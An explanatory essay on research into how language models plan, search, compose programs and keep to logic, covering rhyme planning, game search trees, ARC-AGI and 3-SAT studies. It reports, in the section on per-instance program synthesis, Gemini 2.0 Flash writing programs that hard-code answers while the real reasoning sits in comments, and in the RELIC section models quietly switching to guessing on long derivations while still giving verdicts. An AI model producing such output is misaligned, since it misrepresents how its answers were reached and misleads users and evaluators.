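Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, looked for textbook search methods inside Llama 3.1 8B. Breadth-first search visits every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, then continues outward. If the model used breadth-first or depth-first search, points should appear in its successive layers in the order that method visits them. The researchers found neither order. As the model processed the prompt, its attention shifted in a cascade toward the correct path, and its representations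 of the goal and its competitor gradually moved apart. They describe this as "policy-dependent shifts", where a policy is a rule that maps a situation directly to an action.

That sounds like amortized selection, but the list-merging network would fail the same test because it processes all the points at once, in no particular order. The result is evidence against two step-by-step methods, but it does not rule out parallel search.

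### Two rhymes at once

The last word of a rhyming couplet has to both rhyme and make sense, so the rest of the line has to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme.

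These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

The model thus held at least two candidates, and one could take over when the other was removed. Explicit search also requires testing candidates, and the experiment doesn't show the model testing "habit" and rejecting it. The sound of "grab it" might activate several rhyming words at once, with the model using the most strongly activated one, which would be amortized selection. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed planned words in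 the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

Smaller models seem to plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if it causes the later word and shapes the words leading up to it. They studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the second line was no better suited to it. The largest model planned over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it produced "an" rather than "a" partly because features for "accountant" were already active.

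In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin replaced all of a model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the original finding applies rather than refuting it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports that interpretation. It found that information about the coming rhyme becomes readable at the line break as models get larger, although the models may not use it.

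### Looking ahead from a half-written answer

When a model writes out its search, anyone can read it. But the model still has to look ahead within a forward pass, because it must choose each step before writing it. If it can't look far enough ahead, it must either try some wrong routes and backtrack, or guess.

The models of 2023 and 2024 often guessed. In a test by Aoki and colleagues, irrelevant premises misled them most in the early steps. The researchers gave the models the correct steps up to some point, then had them continue with one of two premises about the same person, only one of which led to the answer. When many steps remained, the models typically chose the wrong premise more than half the time. They made fewer errors closer to the answer, and this pattern was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The researchers' explanation is that the models could keep track of only a few future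 steps and fell back on heuristics when the answer was further away.

### Four-in-a-row

Newer models write much longer reasoning, and it often looks like search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, checked whether models use the searches they write. They had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board until one has four in a line. The full reasoning was available for 14 of the models. They used GPT-5 to turn each of the 9,696 reasoning traces from these models into a search tree, showing the moves the model considered, the replies it expected, and so on.

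The models rarely looked far ahead. On average, the longest line of play a model considered in a turn was between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 moves for people, but this was inferred from the moves they made, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more options for their next move won more often, and depth no longer predicted winning once the researchers controlled for this breadth.

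Next, the researchers studied how the trees affected the choice of move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply cuts this to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the best reply cuts it to 1. A shortsighted player, who looks only at the position right after the first move, chooses A, while a player who uses minimax, which passes the values of later positions back up the tree, chooses B.

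The researchers scored positions with a formula that counts patterns such as three pieces in a row, then compared how well the shortsighted method and minimax predicted the models' moves. The shortsighted method did better for every model. It alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for minimax alone.

They also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again.

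| Deleted from the reasoning | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0–2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0–1.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper lines of play after the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The written reasoning clearly mattered, but the deeper lines of play hardly did. However, a paragraph about the chosen move might already state what a deeper line had shown, for example that the move wins by force. Leaving that paragraph in would then preserve the result of looking ahead even after the deeper line was removed.

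This planning meets the definition of explicit search, although the title calls it "myopic". The models generated several candidates, assessed them and chose one, even if they mostly looked only one move ahead. But some amortized selection came first. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which moves these were made the choice much easier to predict, which means that much of the selection had happened before any candidate appeared in the text.

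### Training models on A* search

If models don't search well by themselves, researchers can try to teach them. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, used A*, a classic search algorithm from 1968, to train models to write proofs in ordinary language. A* always continues with the item that has the lowest value of

*f* = *w* + *h*

where *w* is the cost of getting to that item and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. In this study the cost of a statement is the number of layers of reasoning beneath it. The estimate *h* is known as a heuristic, but it can't make a proof invalid, since it only affects the order in which A* applies the rules. If *h* is never too high, A* finds the shortest proof.

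Suppose we add to the island problem the fact that the wind is strong, and the goal is still to prove that Mill School is empty. "The ferry stays in port" takes one step to prove and is two steps from the goal, so *f* = 3. Nothing that follows from the wind leads to the school, so a perfect estimate gives the wind fact an infinite *h*, and A* never explores it. If *h* is zero for everything, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, an older method, which explores the wind along with the other facts and also proves that Hill Market is empty.

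Opedal and colleagues trained two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to imitate written records of such searches. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct proofs, and in some versions rewarded efficient proofs more. A proof counted as correct only if every step it needed was valid. The models solved almost none of the problems before training. After it, the larger one solved up to 93.5% of the problems in ProofWriter, a standard set. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given examples in its prompt but no special training, solved 79.6%.

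A second set of problems had longer proofs and more dead ends. On these, models that imitated A* with perfect estimates wrote efficient proofs but got relatively few right. Models that imitated Dijkstra's algorithm got more right but took many unnecessary steps. A search with perfect estimates takes few useless steps, so a model that imitates it has to recognize the useful ones within a forward pass, which is amortized selection. Records of Dijkstra's algorithm also include the unproductive steps, so a model that imitates them can explore in the text.

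The test problems came from the same datasets as the training problems, so high scores alone don't show that the Llama models learned a general method of proof, just as they didn't for Zhang and colleagues' BERT.

### Missing ability or missing training

A model's fixed number of layers limits how long a route it can follow in one pass, however much it is trained. But the failures described above occur well below that limit. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, an eight-layer transformer with long enough vectors can look 33 steps ahead, while the eight-layer network that Xu and colleagues trained managed three.

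Much of the gap comes from how they trained it. If a network sees only six-step problems and learns only from the final answer, a method that handles two of the steps gets no credit, so training can't build on partial success. Xu and colleagues point out that small transformers can learn at least 15 steps when the training problems range from short to long. In their own experiment, no model learned six-step problems directly, but models trained on at most five steps did better than guessing on problems of up to eight, so they had evidently learned something they could repeat.

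The A* results are an even clearer case of missing training, because the same small models went from almost no correct proofs to more than 90% correct. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer network can learn to write out a depth-first search from suitably chosen examples and then apply the method to new graphs.

Saparov and colleagues' results on larger graphs are harder to explain this way. They trained their networks on practically unlimited data designed to teach search, and larger networks did no better. But the largest had 60 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and the researchers say much larger models might learn to search. Their experiment shows that learning to search can be difficult even with good data.

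A lack of training therefore seems the better explanation for most failures of written search so far. There is less evidence about search within a single pass. Researchers have found list merging only in networks trained solely on graphs, and in large models there is evidence only for chains of a few steps and for a few candidates held at once.

### Adding dead ends

One experiment on written search would ask a model to find a route through a graph, keeping the route at ten steps while adding more and more dead ends. The points would have random names, and each would have several arrows leading in and several leading out, so that working backward would be no easier than working forward. A model that searches explicitly should write more as the number of dead ends grows, and stay accurate for as long as it has room to write. A model that uses amortized selection should write about the same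 amount however many dead ends there are, and become less accurate once the graphs no longer resemble those in training.

The four-in-a-row study shows that a model can write out a search without using it, so researchers would also have to edit the text. Where the model has written that a branch is a dead end, they could add an arrow to the graph from that branch to the goal and change the text to match. If the model uses what it finds, its answer should switch to that branch at every depth they test, whether the change is one step from the start or eight.

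A variation of the rhyme experiment could show whether the model tests candidates within a single forward pass. The first line could be changed to "He saw a cigarette and had to grab it", so that "habit" makes sense as the rhyme and "rabbit" doesn't. If the model searches, features for both words should become active at the line break, and those for "rabbit" should fade in later layers because the word doesn't fit the meaning. Blocking the information about the cigarette should then keep the "rabbit" features active. If the model only recognizes what fits, those features should never become active.

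## Whether written reasoning builds a new program for each problem

François Chollet has argued that reasoning models search through possible methods as well as possible moves, and can write themselves a new program when no stored one fits the problem. A model searching only through moves, as in four-in-a-row, already has the rules for moving and winning. Chollet made the argument in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), after tests of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI series of tests.

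In each task of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids (typically three) and then a single grid. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to the single grid. In a made-up example, the first grid of each pair contains several shapes, and the second contains only the largest. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge. Each has its own rule, so knowing the rules of old tasks should help little with new ones.

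### Fetching programs and composing them

Chollet summed up how older models work as "memorize, fetch, apply", much as he had compared language models to a database of programs in 2023. He argued that models can become very good at familiar tasks this way but can't adapt to new ones, and noted that GPT-4o had scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1. To adapt, a model would also have to recombine the functions it knows into a program it has never seen.

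He thought that o3 did this in text. A chain of thought that describes how to solve a task is a program in ordinary language, which the model executes by following it. On his account, o3 generates many such chains, and a second model evaluates them and guides the search. For the task with the shapes, one chain might describe keeping the shape with the most corners and another keeping the largest, and the evaluator would have to rate the second higher.

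The early version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training tasks. Chollet wrote that "we can only speculate" about how it works. The scores don't show how either, because taking many samples would also help a model that made separate attempts and gave the most common answer, without an evaluator or search. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

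Chollet had long recommended symbolic program search, in which the candidates are computer programs, and he named two ways in which o3 fell short of it. When ARC Prize tested o1, o3's predecessor, it noted that Ryan Greenblatt had built a symbolic system. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each task, ordinary software ran them on the example pairs, and the system scored 43%. When the task is to keep the largest shape, a program that keeps the shape with the most corners fails this check if the largest shape in one of the pairs is a plain square. One of the shortfalls Chollet named is that o3's programs are in ordinary language and can't run by themselves, so another model has to judge them, and it may judge badly when the task is unfamiliar.

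He believed o3's other shortcoming was that it depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labeled, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which learned to write chains of thought by reinforcement learning without such examples. ARC Prize concluded that human labels aren't necessary where a program can check the answers, though labels still help a model reason about a wider range of subjects.

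### New programs or familiar ones

As of March 2026, even the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without written reasoning, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation credits written reasoning with the progress since late 2024, but argues that it works well only in domains where the training data are thorough and software can check the answers.

A more sophisticated kind of fetching is still possible. A developer could have a model invent millions of ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the successful reasoning. A new task would then resemble many old ones and require little composing. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colors, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is how ARC tasks color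 them. This is good evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data, but not that it had memorized the rule for that task.

A long chain of thought doesn't prove that a model is composing a new program either. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) mentions a task on which Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning. The standard Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 tokens, which is hardly enough to write down one method, let alone compare several.

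ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder for a model to fetch an existing program. It consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. To make sure the games were different enough, the ARC Prize Foundation checked whether a single program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. In March 2026 all the leading models scored below 1% overall.

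Some of their failures looked like attempts to retrieve a known program when none was suitable. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one of three common errors was mistaking a new game for a known one. The Decoder reported that in one game, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed a mirror effect but then considered Tetris and other familiar games. Another common error was learning correctly what one action did but drawing the wrong general rule from it.

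### The notes GPT-6 Astra kept

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in a second set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra also invented a compact notation for the games. The following notes come from two nearby moments in a game called s5i5, where the player clicks on controls to turn a mechanism and change the length of its parts. The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 stand for the colors of the parts. (ARC Prize explained the notes only briefly, so some details of this reading are guesses.)

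| Astra's note | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1… | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, with part 8 pointing down. Part 14 has a length of 1. |
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | First lengthen part 8 to 3, then pull part 10 back to 2, then shorten part 8 to 1. |
| 9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11) | To shorten part 9, click at (39,4). To rotate, click at (49,18). To lengthen part 14, click at (59,11). |

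The first line records the state of the game, the second is a plan, and the third translates operations into clicks. Separating them helps as it does in a computer program, because the plan can refer to "extend" without repeating where to click, and the list of controls still works when the plan changes.

The game s5i5 is public, so Astra may have seen material about it in training. If it hadn't, it wrote these notes for an unfamiliar game by combining familiar ingredients, such as coordinates and lists of steps. That would fit Chollet's description of composing, in which only the combination has to be new. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said the key question was how robust the ability is. ARC Prize didn't test whether editing the notes would change Astra's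 moves, so the notes may not reflect everything that determined those moves.

### Why the set-up changed the score

The two set-ups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, the model keeps the notes it writes. The second set-up also keeps the model's reasoning, which users can't see, and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), on the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, gives the likely reason this matters so much. The standard set-up discarded all private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games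 from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort are more puzzling.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with more memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard set-up, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the set-up keeps, while a model on low effort thinks in private and then loses the result. Keeping private reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the 96.7% in the top row, since there should have been little of it to keep. Summarizing the old conversation may account for much of the improvement, but ARC Prize did not test the two changes separately.

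The low scores of spring 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against composing than they seemed. Working out an unfamiliar game takes many moves, and a model that loses most of its conclusions after each move can't compose much, even if it is good at composing.

### Programs that can be run

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then wrote a second for the combat rules and a third for moving guards, as well as one that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The test used a system that *PRO-LONG* (2026) introduced, in which models write code to read the board, simulate the effects of moves, and plan ahead by breadth-first search.

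Chollet's first objection to o3 does not apply here, because the programs run and their predictions can be checked against the game. But the result measures the model and its tools together, and the human players had no code to help them.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models…?* (Rodionov, 2026) tested how much a running program helps by comparing versions of an agent that could all write and run code. One only had to keep a description of the game in words, and another also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The version with the strictest requirements had to replay every recorded move in its simulation and reproduce each screen exactly.

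With GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games, the version with a description in words scored higher than the one with a plain simulation, 58.9% to 51.2% at high effort and 72.5% to 69.7% at extra-high effort. The version with replay checks scored highest, at 65.6% and 74.8%, but used more than three times as much computing as the one with words. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both of these versions completed all 183 levels.

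Keeping a runnable program evidently mattered less than Chollet's objection suggests. But the version with words could still write short throwaway scripts, so the experiment doesn't show that words alone are enough. Each version also played each game only once per setting, and both models came out after the public games, so their training data may have included material about those games.

### Choosing between code and direct reasoning

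In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) made building a new program an explicit step. Their method, per-instance program synthesis, handles each question as follows.

1. Before it starts on the question, the model rates itself from 0 to 1 on ten points, such as how easy the problem is to formalize and how likely its code is to run properly.
2. A small classifier uses these ratings to choose between writing code and reasoning in an ordinary chain of thought.
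3. If it chooses code, the model converts the question into a structured list of facts and writes a program that takes the list as input.
4. An evaluator, made up of a language model and software that runs the code, looks for syntax errors, unfinished parts, the wrong type of answer, and answers that the model has simply written into the program.
5. The model revises the facts or the program until the evaluator finds no fault or the attempts run out.

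Questions about emotions usually suit a chain of thought, while counting problems usually suit code. The evaluator never sees the correct answer.

The check for written-in answers is there because models often write programs that don't carry out the reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in more than half of its programs for problems suited to code, when tested with an older method that asks for code and runs the first version. In one example, the model had to count the large objects in a picture. Instead of writing code to count them, it reasoned in the comments, which a computer ignores, and then typed in the numbers 2 and 1. The program added them to get 3, but the correct answer was 1.

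The researchers tested the method on 30 sets of problems and averaged the scores with the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. For example, the harmonic mean of 90% and 10% is 18%, while their ordinary average is 50%. The new method scored 8.6 percentage points higher than the older one with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.7 higher with o4-mini and 0.8 higher with GPT-4.1-mini. For about a quarter of the questions, only one of the two approaches, code or a chain of thought, gave the right answer, and the system with Gemini chose the correct one 65% of the time.

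On a group of 23 especially hard tasks, the full method scored 20.8%. It scored 18.3% without the choice between code and direct reasoning, 12.9% when the researchers also removed the rounds of checking and revision, and 4.3% when they removed the structured list of facts as well. Removing the list of facts lowered the score the most, followed by removing the checking and revision. The evaluator can only confirm that a program computes something, so it can't detect when the model has misread the question and written a working program for a different one.

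### Small models in people's heads

Some cognitive scientists think that people reason in a similar way. A person can't consider everything they know each time a question comes up. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people instead build a small mental model for the problem at hand and reason inside it. In symbols,

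P(*A* | *M*) ≈ P(*A* | *τ*, *K*)

where *A* is the answer, *τ* is the problem, *K* is everything the person knows, and *M* is the small model. The approximation is good if *M* contains what matters.

To test this, the researchers gave people stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, and asked how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried, and who would win next. These judgments depend on one another. If a rower thought to be strong loses to a weak one, the loser may be weaker than believed or may not have been trying, and the more likely one explanation is, the less the other is needed.

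The researchers also built a computer version of the theory. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each story and wrote a short program that related strength, effort and results, with probabilities for whatever was uncertain. A standard algorithm then calculated the answers. If an athlete in the story had just had an energy drink, for instance, the program might multiply that athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

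This system's answers were generally closer to people's than those of Llama alone, with or without a chain of thought. The gap was largest when the stories included unexpected details that other participants had made up. Llama alone tended to overreact to surprises, sometimes reversing its opinion of two runners after a single upset. The researchers suggest that language models may be relatively good at finding relevant knowledge but worse at fitting it together. They didn't test any reasoning models, which they expect to do better. They gave the system example programs for similar sports. Similar answers also don't prove that people use a similar method.

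Wong and colleagues treat building the model and reasoning with it as separate stages. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026), the two alternate. Someone planning a route through a maze would at first have almost nothing in mind except the start and the goal. They would imagine taking a step, look for obstacles just ahead, add any they found to the mental model, and imagine the next step. Obstacles they no longer needed would gradually fade from memory.

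In two earlier experiments, people planned routes through mazes whose walls stayed hidden until they moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time theory's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what they did. For a rival theory, in which people pick the set of walls most useful for planning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.74. The just-in-time theory has so far succeeded only in tasks where everything relevant is close by and people can look again whenever they want. Astra worked on the maze game in a similar way, adding rules for combat and moving guards to a program that at first dealt only with navigation.

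### Whether composing a program is opposed to deduction

The island problem came with its rules written out. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to infer the rules from a limited number of moves, and this inference isn't deductive. A block that has stopped at walls twenty times may still go through the next one. But once the player settles on a set of rules, working out what they imply is deduction. If blocks always stop at walls, a block two squares from a wall can't move three squares toward it.

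Running a program is deduction in the same sense, because the code supplies the premises and each new state follows from the code and the state before it. The conclusions are guaranteed to hold in the simulated game, but they are guaranteed to hold in the real game only if the program has that game's rules right. Rodionov's replay checks can show that a program agrees with every move so far, but not that it will be right about the next level.

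The island's four rules can themselves count as a program. In the programming language Prolog, programs consist of facts and if-then rules much like those, and the same general procedure runs all of them. Forward chaining likewise works for any island, so a deductive reasoner that applies it to new premises can also be described as writing a new program for each problem.

The two views still differ on what carries out the program. When Astra writes code, an ordinary computer runs it exactly. When the program is a chain of thought, the model has to carry it out itself, which on Chollet's account of o3 means following instructions it has just composed. If a model can do that as reliably with unfamiliar instructions as with familiar ones, it has a general procedure for following instructions, which is very close to what the rival view claims. If it can do so only when the instructions resemble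 those in training, the program as a whole is new, but the model is still retrieving each step. Composing a program replaces deduction only in cases like the counting program, where the answer came from somewhere else and the code just displayed it.

Llama's main weakness in the sports stories was reasoning coherently with what it knew. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed in ARC-AGI-3, it was more often because they hadn't found the rules. ARC Prize observes that once the newest models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. But playing well is a lenient test of deduction, because a player sees the result of every move and can recover from a bad inference, while a single invalid step invalidates a proof.

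## Whether models keep to the rules of logic: validity and consistency

When Zhou and colleagues renamed the terms in logic problems, models' answers changed about a third of the time, although the correct answers stayed the same. The models may have been biased toward answers that sounded plausible, matched something in their training data, or made random errors. To separate these causes, researchers need a task that lets them vary each one without changing the logic.

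### Decoding shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding it means moving each letter back three places. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose this task because three things can vary separately:

- the number of places to count;
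- how common the shift is in online text (13 is by far the commonest, because forums use it to hide spoilers);
- whether the hidden word is an ordinary one, such as "mariner", or nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, which all came out before reasoning models, were tested on decoding seven-letter strings in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet, at every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time.

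A system that followed the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift. GPT-4's accuracy instead fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered toward 25, which is the same as moving one letter forward. We would expect this from a procedure with a small chance of error at each place counted. Some errors had a recognizable cause, such as moving a letter back 6 places instead of forward 6 for a shift of 20. But accuracy also jumped at 13, which takes the most counting, and it was much higher for ordinary words than for nonsense. A statistical analysis that included all three factors found that each had its own effect.

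The researchers also compared the letters GPT-4 had written out with the answer it then gave.

| | All letters decoded correctly | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 4, ordinary words | 26% | 53% |
| Shift 4, nonsense | 21% | 8% |
| Shift 13, ordinary words | 16% | 70% |
| Shift 13, nonsense | 16% | 26% |

The written steps were about as accurate for nonsense as for words, so plausibility had little effect on them. It had more effect when the model combined the letters into an answer. For example, after writing S, T, A, Z, a model might answer STAY. As a result, faulty steps often led to a right answer, and correct steps sometimes led to a wrong one. At shift 4, two thirds of the correctly decoded nonsense strings still ended in a wrong answer. At shift 13, most of the right answers for ordinary words did not follow from the steps before them, so they also fail as deductions.

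GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same problem with numbers in place of letters. The letter version also requires the model to recall each letter's position in the alphabet, so the swap is not quite a pure renaming. But even when the prompt listed the positions, GPT-4 made many mistakes on the letter version and still did best at 13.

Discussing the study, a LessWrong reader argued that a bag of heuristics should do best on the most common shift, 13, and a general algorithm on the simplest, 1. GPT-4 did well on both, so the reader concluded that it has some of each. The researcher who proposed the heuristics hypothesis replied that the model might have a separate heuristic for each one-letter move (a to b, b to c) and a limited ability to chain them. Accuracy would then fall with larger shifts even without a general algorithm.

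Shift 1 is a poor test for the reader's purpose because it is both simple and common in cipher tutorials. The recovery toward shift 25 is better evidence, since 25 is simple but not one of the shifts the researchers list as common. The author's alternative is that the model uses a set of one-letter moves. If a model can chain these moves any number of times, they form a general procedure, so this is a rival explanation only if the chaining breaks down at some fixed length or for particular letters. The study doesn't go into that much detail, but the author points out that researchers could look inside a model for the separate moves.

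### Logic problems with no plausible answer

Random logic problems have no answer that sounds right, so a model can't rely on plausibility. The task in a 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three parts, each a variable or its negation, and holds if at least one part is true. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) presented such problems as food orders. For example, Jay, who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, is satisfied if the order includes nachos, includes ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model has to find an order that satisfies everyone, or report that there isn't one.

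How hard a random problem is depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. There are eight ways to set three variables, and a clause rules out only one of them. With *n* variables and *m* clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

For ten variables, that comes to about 71 solutions with 20 clauses, 3 with 43 clauses and 0.02 with 80. With 20 clauses, sensible guesses soon find a solution. With 80, nearly any few choices lead to a contradiction, so a solver can quickly rule out every assignment. In between, solutions are few, and a solver can follow a wrong choice for a long time before reaching a contradiction. The difficulty peaks at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where a random problem is as likely to have a solution as not. Rules of thumb that work well on either side of the peak help little there.

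Hazra and colleagues tested models on about 5,000 problems with up to ten variables. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy problems but scored about 10% on the hard ones. They also did better when a problem had more solutions, as would be expected if they were guessing. The researchers suggest that models may treat a long list of clauses as a sign that there is no solution, which is similar to the cue BERT could have used in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

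DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate on the hard problems than the other models were on the easy ones, and the number of solutions made little difference to its accuracy. It was nearly perfect on Horn problems, a class that includes if-then rules like the island's. Its text reads like a textbook search, in which it sets a variable, works out the consequences, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. Its errors were mostly lapses in carrying out that search. For example, it skipped one of 48 clauses, or kept using a value it had dropped when backtracking. Often it answered that no solution existed while branches were still unexplored.

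These lapses make R1's reasoning neither sound nor complete, but they look like a general procedure carried out carelessly, not a set of rules about menus. However, R1's search was much less orderly when the same problem was presented as a menu than when it was written in logical notation. A ten-variable problem is also small, with only 1,024 possible answers, while ordinary software solves problems with thousands of variables.

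### When the derivation gets too long

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can apply a set of rules they have never seen. The rules form a grammar. Suppose S can become A B, A can become C D, and B can become E F, while C, D, E and F stand for the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. The grammar then generates the string "t43 t51 t66 t72", but not the same string with its first two symbols swapped. Showing that a grammar generates a string means deriving it from S, so each problem amounts to a small proof.

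The researchers generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of the first kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. In tests run in April and May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 70.4% and 59.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%. On the largest grammars, every model scored close to chance.

A standard parsing algorithm takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. The models wrote more as the strings grew to, at most, about a dozen symbols. Beyond that they wrote less, although they had used only around a tenth of the space available. In its visible reasoning, GPT-4.1 tended to derive short strings from the rules, but on longer ones it switched to guessing from features such as length. One response correctly rejected a string, but on the grounds that it lacked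 a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". They could not read the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so they infer the same switch from how much those models wrote. The switch makes low scores harder to interpret, since a model that resorts to guessing at 40 symbols may have been able to carry out the derivation. But it also means the verdict didn't depend on the derivation. A sound reasoner that gave up would report that it had no answer, although the prompt required the models to finish with "yes" or "no".

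### Easy questions, asked more than once

The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about consistency, though not about long deductions. It tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions fall into 136 families, each with an original question and three versions that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

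The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%.

The fall to 86% could come from random errors rather than sensitivity to wording. A model that has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, and longer runs less often. To find out whether wording matters, one would have to compare how much the answers vary between versions with how much they vary when the model gets the same version again.

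Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model that misses a wisp of steam but counts correctly will give the wrong number, because it has reasoned validly from a false premise. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text, as expected if the mistake comes before the reasoning starts. The category closest to formal deduction, in which a model has to manipulate symbols by rule and ignore their meaning, has only 32 questions.

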